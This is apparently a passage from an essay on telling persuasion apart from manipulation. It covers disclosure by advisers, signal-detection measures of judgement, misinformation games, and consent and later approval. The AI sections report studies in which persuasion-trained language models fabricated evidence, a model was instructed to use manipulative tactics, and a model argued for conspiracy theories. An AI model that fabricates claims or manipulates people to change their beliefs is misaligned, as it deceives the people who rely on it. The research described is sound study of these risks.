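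Investors whose advisers wanted a high or low estimate ended up further from the truth than those whose advisers wanted an accurate one. This happened even when investors knew that their advisers had no extra information, so in this setting at least, having all the facts did little to protect investors. Given a choice between an adviser's story and a description of the process that had really produced the results, investors chose the adviser's story 49% of the time.

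### What makes a claim inspectable

A client should be able to find out with reasonable effort whether his adviser's claim is misleading, without having to know everything she knows. She can make this possible by stating her sources, disclosing her interests, mentioning the strongest fact on the other side and giving him a practical way to check the claim.

An adviser should tell her client where her evidence comes from and how she selected it. Suppose she says truthfully that a fund beat the market in eight of the last ten years. This is fairly impressive if it is the only fund she looked at. But if her firm runs 50 funds, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, we would expect two or three of them to do at least that well by luck. Stating the source also helps the client catch made-up claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*,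 Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that such claims became more than four times as common when they trained language models solely to shift a listener's belief.

Disclosing an adviser's interest can do little to help people judge her advice. Barron and Fries fully disclosed advisers' incentives to some investors, and it didn't bring the average investor any closer to the truth. A client who learns that his adviser earns a commission knows that her advice may be wrong, but not how. The more successful warnings about the chatbot that steered people towards harmful choices pointed to particular phrases in its replies.

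Telling him the strongest contrary fact helps him more, because he might never have thought to ask about it. It is also much less work for the adviser than telling him everything. She can leave out most of the prospectus as long as she mentions the fact most likely to change his mind, and she usually knows which one that is. Where the facts are already public, the equivalent is to offer the best rival interpretation. The entrepreneur, for example, would have to admit that all five of his startups might count.

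The client also needs a check that is worth making. Suppose an independent expert would charge him 400 to review the proposal, and he thinks there is a one in five chance that the expert would find a problem costing him 1,500 a year. If he looks only one year ahead, the check is worth 300 to him, so he skips it. An adviser who knows this can count on him to skip it, just as she can count on him not to reach page 212 of the prospectus, where the fee is. If she prints both fees on one line and tells him where to confirm them, he can check them in a minute.

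Not everyone who argues has to provide all this. A barrister may leave out a fact that hurts her case, because her opponent has every reason to raise it and the judge will hear them both. Opponents are only a partial safeguard, since rival persuaders in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model tend to offer stories that fit past results too well. But a client alone with his adviser lacks even that protection.

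The adviser who omits the fee could meet most of these conditions. She could give a source for everything she said, admit to her commission and correctly point out that the fee is in a public document. But her client doesn't know that funds charge different fees, so he has no reason to look, and she is relying on that. She could correct this in one sentence by telling him that the new fund costs 2,000 a year, that his present one costs 500, and why she thinks the difference is worth paying. If he already knew both fees from working in the industry, the omission wouldn't take advantage of him.

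## Measuring whether influence made people judge better

Suppose a regulator wants to know which advisers persuade their clients and which manipulate them. It has to show the clients both good and bad proposals and test whether the advice left them better or worse at telling the two apart. Counting the clients who change their minds would not help, because both kinds of adviser try to change minds. A client who moves to the expensive fund may have weighed both funds' fees or never have heard of them, and a client who stays put may have seen through a bad argument or missed a good one.

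### A lesson and a warning

Suppose a woman reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones in random order and says which she believes. She accepts 70 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. We can compare two ways of influencing her, a lesson in checking sources and a general warning that much of what she reads is misleading.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right verdicts out of 200 | Sensitivity (d′) |
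|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 |
| After the lesson | 80 | 25 | 155 | 1.52 |
| After the warning | 55 | 26 | 129 | 0.77 |

The lesson reduces the number of falsehoods she believes by 15, and the warning by 14. The lesson also helps her recognise more truths, while the warning makes her reject 15 truths she used to accept. Testing her only on false claims would make the two seem about equally good.

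Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. In the simplest version, she accepts a claim if its plausibility to her passes some threshold. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. Her sensitivity is how well she tells true claims from false ones, measured by the difference in average plausibility between the two. Her response bias is how ready she is to accept claims of either kind, which depends on her threshold.

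Let H be the proportion of true claims she accepts and F the proportion of false ones. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and a common measure of response bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

At first, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.78. This means that if she saw one true claim and one false one, she would find the true one more plausible about 71% of the time. The lesson raises this to 86%. The warning leaves it at 71% but moves c from −0.14 to 0.26, so she is more reluctant to believe any claim, true or false.

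The warning in this example is fairly realistic. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that disbelieving a truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may suffer more harm than someone who thinks phone masts cause COVID-19.

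Still, a change of threshold can sometimes be an improvement. If 900 of every 1,000 claims she met were true, the woman would get 690 verdicts right before either treatment, 795 after the lesson and only 569 after the warning. If 900 were false, the warning would raise her score from 610 to 721. In general, she should accept a claim when

(how likely a true claim is to seem this plausible) / (how likely a false claim is to seem this plausible)

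is greater than

(share of claims that are false × cost of believing a falsehood) / (share that are true × cost of rejecting a truth).

The judge who thought a wrongful conviction was three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal was right to ask for more evidence, but this did not make her better at weighing it. Similarly, the people Smith and colleagues warned about a manipulative chatbot were right to be suspicious of it. A true warning about a particular source can improve someone's judgement, but a warning about everything they read is unlikely to, since most of the news people see is true.

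Some people also have different thresholds for different claims. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish myside bias, a tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views, from sensitivity and the overall threshold. Suppose a voter accepts 85% of true claims and 60% of false ones when they favour her party, but 50% and 22% when they favour the other party. Her sensitivity is almost the same for both sets of claims, at 0.78 and 0.77, but she demands far more evidence for those that favour the other party. A campaign could widen the gap between her thresholds without making her worse at telling true claims from false ones on either side.

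### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Psychologists have tried to improve sensitivity on a large scale. Their best-known method comes from inoculation theory, the idea that a weak dose of misinformation prepares people to resist stronger doses. Over a million people have played Bad News, a free online game in which they win followers by spreading misinformation, and so learn six common techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories.

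*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), an early trial, reported that playing the game Bad News lowered people's ratings of the reliability of misleading headlines by 0.60 standard deviations relative to a control group. But players could have given lower ratings either because they had learned to recognise misleading headlines or because they had come to distrust headlines in general.

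Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, to separate these possibilities. Players had rated headlines on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the researchers used a measure that uses the whole scale. It is roughly the chance that someone will rate a random true headline above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the true and false headlines were comparable, neither game improved this score, and players just called more headlines of both kinds false.

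Two results for Bad News seemed to be exceptions. In the game's first evaluation, by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, players' discrimination improved. But the true headlines described events so widely covered that nearly everyone already believed them, so a rise in general suspicion may have affected only the false ones. In a later study, by Iyengar and colleagues, 1,002 Indian adults improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

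Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, checked this by giving the same headlines to 150 Indian adults and swapping the two sets for half of them. The average score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. A Bayesian analysis found these data about ten times as likely if the game made no difference as if it did. Some of the results now look like this:

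| Trial of Bad News | People tested | Change in discrimination | Change towards general suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | About 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden | 198, including controls | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.47 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | None detected | None detected |

The changes are in standard deviations, and those for Basol's trial cover only players. The last trial had no control group, and people rated only eight headlines each time, two of them true. With so few true headlines, one that happens to sound implausible can greatly change a person's score.

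Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. This is a serious reply to the critics because it uses the same theory they did and far more data.

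The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this evidence fairly persuasive, but he points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data come from the research group's own studies. Combining 33 studies doesn't remove a flaw they all share. For instance, if the false headlines were unusually emotional and the true ones unusually calm, people could improve their scores just by rejecting emotional language. They would then be more likely to disbelieve an accurate report of a disaster. Stafford also mentions an independent study in which inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

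There is reasonable evidence that some forms of inoculation help people sort headlines chosen by the developers, but little independent evidence that the game Bad News does. The game may teach only half of the skill. Seabrooke and colleagues note that it concentrates on spotting misinformation and teaches little about recognising true news. They add that reputable newspapers sometimes use the same techniques as misinformation, such as polarising language.

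One remedy is to let people practise on both kinds of headline and tell them when they are wrong. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added such exercises to the game in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In one experiment with 2,558 people, the game with exercises improved discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, while the game alone didn't improve it. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In another experiment the improvement was 0.19, which would move the same person to about the 58th.

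Seabrooke and colleagues also dismiss as negligible the effect in a study of 516 Swedish school students, who improved from 0.87 to 0.91 after playing Bad News. They put the effect at 0.06 standard deviations but report that it was highly significant. An effect that small would not be statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison of 516 students, so the improvement was probably larger. The game may not have caused it, however, since the students saw the same headlines twice and there was no control group.

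### Whether the skill lasts and carries over

Most of these experiments test people minutes after the training, on headlines the researchers selected, and ask them directly how reliable each one is. Outside an experiment, people have to think of checking a post without being asked, while they are looking at something else.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use the training unprompted. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed and could like or share posts. Partway through, some watched a 90-second video about emotional manipulation, while others watched an unrelated one.

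The training video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one experiment, where all the posts in the feed were invented and were either emotionally manipulative or neutral. The effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations. The video had no effect on sharing when the feed also contained other kinds of manipulation, such as personal attacks, or when it consisted of real posts.

This is good evidence that recognising a technique in a test doesn't guarantee that people will notice it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how well they judge what is true. The researchers measured how emotional the real posts were, not whether they were accurate, and someone who keeps sharing a moving and accurate post hasn't made a mistake. People also share things they don't believe, for example to make fun of them.

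Training can also wear off. According to Leder and colleagues, earlier research found that the effect of inoculation games fades unless people do exercises to strengthen their memory. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) examines how long such effects last. In its first study, people read a message meant to protect them from misinformation about climate change. Either immediately, about ten days later or about thirty days later, they saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. They then estimated what proportion of scientists agree that humans are.

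This is a sensible way to measure whether one piece of protection lasts, but it doesn't test whether people have gained a lasting skill. Someone might remember for a month that climate scientists agree and still be fooled by a similar petition about vaccines. To show that their capacity to judge had improved, researchers would have to test them later on unfamiliar subjects, with sound petitions as well as misleading ones.

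### What AI persuasion experiments measure

Many experiments on conversational AI measure only how much people's opinions or behavior change. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is a more serious outcome than a rating on a scale, but we can't tell from it whether the donors understood what their money would do, or whether they would have given just as readily to a worse charity.

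In an earlier experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They also checked the accuracy of about 467,000 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less than filling them with information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

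Information-rich arguments may not improve people's judgement, even though they offer more to inspect, because nobody can check dozens of claims during a short conversation. If people are persuaded by the amount of evidence and can't tell how much of it is false, an influencer who invents evidence has an advantage over one who looks it up.

Wei and colleagues, whose models fabricated evidence more often after training, show how this can happen. Using records of trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, they had one language model act as prosecutor and another as juror, and rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for increasing the juror's belief that it should convict. In one version, the juror began with a 10% probability of convicting. Before training, one small prosecutor model raised this probability by 49 percentage points on average over three exchanges. After training,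 the same model raised it by 86 points, to about 96%.

The juror's final belief in guilt averaged 96%, which left very little room to separate strong cases from weak ones. At most 8 of every 100 cases could have ended below 50%, so a juror who convicts above 50% would convict at least 92 of every 100 defendants, however weak the evidence against some of them. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish it from fabrication.

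The models often failed to recognise their own fabricated claims as false when the researchers asked about them, so the prosecutor was not always lying in the ordinary sense. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty.

These results are evidence about what the training rewards, not about human jurors. Rewarding the prosecutor for making the juror more *accurate* would be closer to the judgement criterion, but this would require knowing who was really guilty, which we can't be sure of from a 1750 verdict.

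In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked for manipulative tactics as well as changes of mind. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had a hidden aim but was not given those instructions and was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

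In the policy conversations, the researchers used another model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's policy views and getting them to sign petitions. In the investment task, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already held, but no better at reversing them or getting people to invest part of their bonus. In the health task, it was better at reversing people's preferences.

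The eight tactics don't include leaving out important facts, so these results don't show that manipulation often adds little to persuasion. Both versions of the model argued for one side, as did the cards. An adviser could calmly describe the expensive fund and never mention its fee without using any of the eight tactics. The less openly manipulative version may therefore have relied on other weaknesses in people's judgement.

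The results for individual tactics are also hard to interpret. Appeals to fear and guilt went with smaller changes of mind, while disparaging other people or groups went with larger ones. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so we can't tell whether fear puts people off or the model used it when someone was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues measured behaviour carefully, but their questions had no right answers. The investment funds and food supplements were fictional, and reasonable people can disagree about the policies. A small change to the investment task would let it measure judgement. The researchers could make the two funds identical except for their fees, then have the model argue for the cheaper fund half the time and the more expensive one the other half. If 80% of people followed its advice in both cases, their choices would show no sensitivity to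 the fees. If 80% followed good advice and 30% followed bad advice, d′ would be about 1.37.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Thomas Costello and colleagues, comes close to this design. In the experiment, 2,724 Americans talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects.

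This result is discouraging because the model's success didn't depend on which side was more likely to be true. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. People seem to have responded reasonably to the information it gave them, as Bianca did when Al gave her false evidence about a bomb. If so, the remedy would be more honest influencers or some way to check their claims, and not necessarily better reasoning by the people they influence.

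An earlier study by Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in 2024, had shown only the hopeful result, that conversations with an AI could reduce belief in a chosen conspiracy theory. The average reduction was about 20%, and it lasted at least two months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. This suggests the effect carried over to other questions, but it could also mean that people had become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general, including true ones.

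### Two debaters and a judge

People who can't check an adviser's claims may do better if another adviser argues against her. Researchers test this by choosing questions with known answers and hiding some of the evidence from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they hadn't read. The judges heard from experts, who had read the story. Either two experts argued for different answers, or one expert argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one expert.

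General suspicion is little help to the judge in the debate, because she has to choose one of two answers and can't reject both. Her accuracy therefore measures discrimination fairly directly. The gap between 74% and 84% is quite large. For comparison, the lesson in checking sources in the earlier example raised the woman's chance of picking the true claim out of a pair from 71% to 86%.

AI debaters can help as well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges answered 88% of questions about stories correctly after reading debates between language models, compared with 60% when they had no help. This comparison alone doesn't show that the disagreement helped, since debates also give judges information about the stories. But judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.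 In Hackenburg's experiments, by contrast, making models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A likely explanation is that a persuasive debater is less likely to mislead judges when an equally persuasive opponent points out its mistakes.

In a more recent study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims on subjects they already had opinions about, such as COVID-19. Hearing two AI advisers on opposite sides made their verdicts up to about 10 percentage points more accurate than hearing one. Even people who began with mistaken views improved somewhat, which matters because they are often the least willing to listen.

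However, debate may improve a judge's verdicts without improving her unaided ability to judge. Suppose she scores 60% alone, 88% with two debaters, and 60% again once they have gone. The debaters helped her only while they were present. This help is legitimate by the judgement criterion, which concerns her capacity in the situation at hand, but it isn't a boost. To find out whether she had learned anything, researchers would have to give her new questions without debaters, preferably some weeks later.

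The kind of question matters too. The questions in these studies had correct answers, and in the debates about stories, each side had text to quote. Two skilled debaters might help a judge less when the question is whether a fund will do well over thirty years, or when the relevant evidence is in documents that neither side wants to mention.

### Questions with no agreed answer

All these measures need someone to say which answers are right. That is possible for fees, drug doses and what happens in a story, but not for whether a patient should choose surgery that carries more risk now but offers a better chance of living five years. Someone who gets more patients to choose surgery hasn't made them more or less accurate.

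We can still test whether people know the facts behind such a choice. A patient should know how many people survive each treatment, and a lesson may help her tell true statements about survival from false ones. We can also test whether irrelevant details affect her decision. In the experiment by McNeil and colleagues, the choice between surgery and radiation depended partly on whether people read survival rates or death rates. If patients who had learned to convert one rate into the other chose radiation equally often with both wordings, that would be some evidence that they were judging better. But the wording would also make no difference if they all did what their surgeon recommended.

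A better test would compare patients' choices with what they themselves care about. Suppose that some patients care most about surviving the first year and others about living five years. After talking with a doctor, 70 of 100 in the first group choose radiation, which is safer at first, but only 20 of 100 in the second group choose it. Using these rates as H and F gives a d′ of about 1.37. If the figures before the conversation were 50 and 40, d′ would have been about 0.25. The increase would mean that the doctor had helped patients choose according to their own values, and measuring it wouldn't require anyone to decide which treatment was best.

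Checking whether patients' treatment choices match their values works only if the researchers ask what patients care about before the doctor talks to them. If they ask only afterwards, a doctor who has talked patients into both a treatment and the values that favour it will get an excellent score. Asking beforehand has limits too, because some patients may not know what they care about until they have thought about it, and the conversation may give them good reasons to change their minds.

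## Why consent and later approval may not show that influence was legitimate

If a doctor talks her patients into a treatment and also into the values that favour it, they will probably be happy with both, and most will sincerely say that she treated them fairly. Asking people is the usual way to check an influence, and often a good one, because they know more than anyone else about their own reasons. But an influence that changes what people choose can also change what they say about that influence. Their answer is then contaminated consent, which is agreement or approval produced by the same influence it is used to defend.

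A patient's consent permits a surgeon to operate. People also treat it as evidence that the surgeon asked for it properly, but it can be poor evidence of that even when it does give permission.

### Agreement at the time

Faden, Beauchamp and King place influences on a range from persuasion to coercion, and judge consent partly by how far other people control it. Manipulation can fall anywhere along the range, so only some of it invalidates consent. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) object that this account gives us no way to tell which manipulation does so.

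They look for one by asking what is wrong with coerced consent. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint has no reasonable alternative, so we don't hold her responsible for handing over the money. Mandava and Millum suggest that manipulation controls someone's consent only if it does the same. Otherwise her consent is valid, provided that she has the capacity to consent and knows what she is agreeing to. They apply this to three kinds of manipulation:

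- Bill tells Anne that his bike is in perfect shape, and she buys it. The brakes don't work. Her consent is invalid, because she agreed to buy a working bike.
- A member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She feels awkward and pays, though on reflection she would rather not have. She knew what he was asking for and could have walked on, so her consent is valid.
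- Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and "forgets" his wallet. John pays for both of them. He could have paid his half and left, so his consent is valid too.

On this view, only deception about the decision itself invalidates consent. Mandava and Millum still think all three tactics disrespect autonomy and need a justification. Suppose researchers know that mothers tend to enrol their children in a vaccine trial when they see other mothers doing so, and have the most enthusiastic women speak first. The mothers who then agree give valid consent, but the researchers wrong them unless the study is important enough and there was no better way to run it. So even people who think manipulated consent is usually valid can't treat valid consent as proof that an influence was legitimate.

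They may be too generous to the manipulator. Suppose the adviser again waits until the third hour of the meeting, but this time her client knows both fees. Nobody has deceived him and he is free to go home, so his signature is valid by this standard. Refusing was a reasonable alternative in that he would have lost nothing by it, but it may not have been much of an alternative because he had stopped thinking about the question.

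Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009) argue in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* that a decision is involuntary only if it is caused by an intentional, illegitimate influence from outside the person. Poverty and fear of illness don't make consent involuntary by themselves, and neither do hallucinations. The US Supreme Court upheld the confession of a man who said voices had told him to confess, because the police hadn't coerced him. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he joins a study that treats his drinking, but a doctor may not tell a patient that she will stop treating him unless he joins her study, because she owes him care.

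If the adviser deliberately exploited her client's tiredness and had no right to do so, his signature may be involuntary. But then we have to know whether the influence was legitimate before we can say whether the consent was voluntary, so it would be circular to use voluntary consent as proof that the influence was legitimate.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener more or less accepts this. He thinks a nudge makes a patient's consent involuntary when the doctor couldn't justify the nudge *to her*, given what doctors owe their patients. In one of his examples, which builds on a real case, Betty has early cervical cancer and refuses surgery, partly because she feels well and partly because she doesn't trust her doctor, who is black. Kiener adds that she thinks white men from her own religious community are almost infallible. The medical team gets a nurse who fits that description to tell her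 to take the evidence seriously and then decide for herself. She does, and agrees to the operation.

The team didn't tell Betty what they were doing, she could hardly have resisted it, and she listened to the nurse for a terrible reason. Kiener still thinks her consent is valid, because the nurse only got her to look at the evidence, and she consented on the basis of that evidence. If she had thought the nurse was telling her to have surgery, and had simply obeyed, her consent might not be valid. Noggle's lever moved towards its proper setting in both versions, but Betty used her own judgement about the surgery only in the first.

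His other case goes the opposite way. Alan says in public that everyone ought to volunteer for medical research, though he never has. Carl, who runs a trial, ambushes him on live television by asking him to join it. Alan sees what Carl is doing and is experienced enough to dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener thinks this consent is invalid because investigators have a duty not to sabotage the decisions of the people they recruit. Mandava and Millum would presumably say that Carl manipulated Alan's circumstances but that Alan's consent is still valid.

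I think both sides are partly right, because consent can bind someone towards one person but not another. Kiener draws on the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that people can disqualify themselves from receiving consent by how they get it. Carl may not be entitled to rely on Alan's consent, but a nurse who takes Alan's blood a week later without knowing about the interview hasn't wronged him.

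### A wager on future consent

Perhaps we should wait and ask people later whether they approve of how they were influenced. Gerald Dworkin proposed something like this for parents in a passage that Chwang quotes. He thought that a parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will one day see that the restriction was wise. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, not on what she welcomes now.

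In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1976) made actual consent the basis of a general account of when we may coerce people for their own good. The consent can come before or after the interference, and in some circumstances a disposition to consent is enough. *The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that we should intervene in someone's life only with her consent, but that the consent may come after the intervention. It defends later consent as a way to protect the freedom of people whose choices are defective. These accounts are mainly about interference, not manipulation, but a manipulator can make the same appeal, often by telling someone who has just discovered the manipulation, "You'll thank me later."

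A person's later approval of an influence may be a product of that influence. Suppose one couple make their daughter go to swimming lessons. Another couple bring their daughter up to believe that gratitude to one's parents is the highest virtue, and that doubting them is a kind of sickness. At twenty, both women approve of how their parents treated them. The second woman's approval is not a fair test of her upbringing, because her parents instilled the beliefs that lead her to approve of it.

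We can't solve this by discounting all approval that an intervention has caused. The swimmer is glad she had lessons because they taught her to swim, and almost any good education affects how people later judge it. The two women differ in whether their upbringing gave them the means to judge it. The swimmer can compare herself with friends who never learned, and may conclude that the first two years were useful and the third was a waste of time. The other daughter's upbringing taught her to treat even asking whether it was good for her as a symptom.

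Influence may also be legitimate without later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interference with people whose decisions are seriously impaired, such as someone about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If he later condemns us for stopping him, it would be wrong to stop him again, but we were still justified the first time as long as we didn't know he would object. His later opinion is therefore a much more reliable guide to how we should treat him from then on than to whether we treated him properly before.

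### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudging famous, say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They offer this standard in response to the complaint that officials who nudge people are imposing their own values. The standard works well when people already know what they want. A smoker who has been trying to quit for years can tell us whether a nudge helped, and we could have predicted his answer before the nudge.

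The standard of making people better off "as judged by themselves" works less well when their preferences follow the nudge. In one of Sunstein's examples, a city supplies every home with clean energy unless the customer opts out to save money. Suppose that after a year, 85 out of 100 customers say they are glad to have clean energy, and that in a similar city where the cheaper supply is the default, 85 out of 100 are glad to have the savings. Each city can claim to have met the standard, though their policies are opposite. Sunstein has acknowledged that the standard may not give a single answer in cases like this.

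As with patients' values, people may have no opinion when asked beforehand, and the default may have produced the opinion they give afterwards. The standard is a good one when the two answers agree, as they do for the smoker. When they don't, a city needs another argument for its default, such as the effect on pollution. It could also make everybody choose when they sign up, but it would then have to decide which supplier to list first.

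The same problem limits Sunstein's remark that manipulation often leaves behind a justified sense of betrayal. The word "justified" matters because people can also feel betrayed by honest advice that turned out badly. And a client whose adviser has charmed him may never feel betrayed.

### When the reflection may be manipulated too

Some philosophers conclude that to tell whether someone's attitudes are her own, we have to know how she came to have them as well as what she thinks of them now. Alfred Mele argues for this with an example about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with ones like Ann's. If the two women now reflect on their lives, they will give the same answers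 for the same reasons. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't. Since their present reflection is the same, the difference must lie in their histories, and in Beth's case the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

John Christman also considers how a desire was formed, but gives more weight to what the person herself would think of that process. Roughly, a desire is her own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. He adds that her reflection must be reasonably rational and free from interference at the time.

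The addition is essential because the new Beth might well be grateful to the dean on learning what he did, since she would hate to be wasting her talent. Her gratitude is the result of the brainwashing, so we shouldn't count it. But then we need to know which of her reflections we can count. If we check her gratitude by asking her to reflect on it further, the dean's men may have shaped that reflection too. We would need another reflection to check each one, and this could go on for ever.

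Asking the old Beth instead would give the right answer here, because she would have been horrified. But earlier selves aren't always better judges. A heroin addict may resist treatment and be very glad of it two years later, and most of us would trust his later opinion. We also can't start from values that nobody else influenced, since we learn how to reflect from parents and teachers we didn't choose.

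The regress is less worrying if we don't require a reflection that nothing could have corrupted. Aristotle's carpenter, whose ruler may be warped, can check it against someone else's. The second ruler may be warped too, but probably not in exactly the same way, so if the two agree, he has some reason to trust both. Similarly, we can check a person's approval against a second opinion that the influencer did not shape, without having to prove that the approval itself is uncorrupted.

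### What approval is worth as evidence

Later approval is evidence that an influence was fair only if people approve more often after fair influence than after manipulation. Suppose we think an influence is as likely to have been fair as manipulative, and that 90% of people approve after either kind while the other 10% complain. If someone approves, the chance that the influence was fair is still 50%. A complaint would also leave it at 50%, since complaints are equally common in both cases.

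Now suppose that an independent adviser examines each case, and that she approves 80% of the fair ones and 30% of the manipulative ones. Her approval raises the chance that the influence was fair to

80 / (80 + 30) = 73%.

If she disapproves, it falls to 20 / (20 + 70), or about 22%. In general,

odds of fairness after approval = odds before × (approval rate if fair / approval rate if manipulative).

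A few other cases show how this works, again starting from even odds:

| Who approves | Approval if fair | Approval if manipulative | Chance it was fair, given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person influenced | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| One independent adviser | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Two advisers who judge separately | 64% | 9% | 88% |
| Members of a group that punishes doubt | 80% | 99% | 45% |

The independent adviser approves less often than the person herself, but her approval is much stronger evidence. A second adviser's approval adds a good deal more, as long as her mistakes are unrelated to her colleague's. If she only reads her colleague's letter and signs it, the figure stays at 73%. In the last row, approval counts slightly against the influence because fair treatment would have left more people with complaints, so a leader whose followers are 99% content should worry us more than one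 whose followers grumble.

Nobody knows these percentages for most real influences. But the arithmetic shows that any proposed safeguard should be judged by whether it makes manipulated people less likely to approve than fairly treated people.

### Ways to get a better answer

People can sometimes consent before the influence starts. Sunstein treats consent to being manipulated as a central question for anyone who thinks manipulation is disrespectful. A smoker may ask a friend to frighten him whenever he reaches for a cigarette, knowing that he'll resent it at the time. Because the request came first, the friend's scare stories can't have produced it. But prior consent covers only what the person had in mind, so the smoker's request doesn't permit the friend to frighten him about his marriage. And someone else may have manipulated the smoker into asking.

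Cooling-off periods help when an influence wears off. In the EU and the UK, people who buy goods online can generally cancel within 14 days, by which time a false sense of urgency should have passed. Alan would also benefit from a day or two away from the cameras. But he has already promised in front of an audience and will be embarrassed to back out, so if he still says yes on Thursday, that answer may be as distorted by pressure as the one he gave on Monday. Waiting also doesn't help a client learn about a fee that his adviser left out.

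Independent advice can supply the missing fact, and it is the most promising of these safeguards if the adviser is really independent. But it is expensive, and the person who needs it most may be the least willing to listen. Appelbaum and colleagues noted in 2009 that there were few data on whether the usual protections for research volunteers worked.

We can also ask whether people would have approved of the opposite influence just as readily. Approval in the two cities fails this test, since customers approved of whichever supply they got. Suppose instead that 85 out of 100 people approved after being steered towards clean energy, but only 30 out of 100 after being steered towards cheaper energy. Something other than the steering would then be affecting their answers, quite possibly the merits of the two supplies.

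To test Beth's approval, we should ask someone who was changed in the opposite direction. If brainwashers had given someone like Ann the old Beth's values, she would be just as pleased with the result. Asking the new Beth instead would make her approval seem to pass, because she would say that she would have hated being made *less* hard-working. Equal approval on both sides doesn't prove manipulation, though. People are content to drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, and have good reason to be, but their contentment is no evidence for one side of the road over the other.

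### Undue influence in English law

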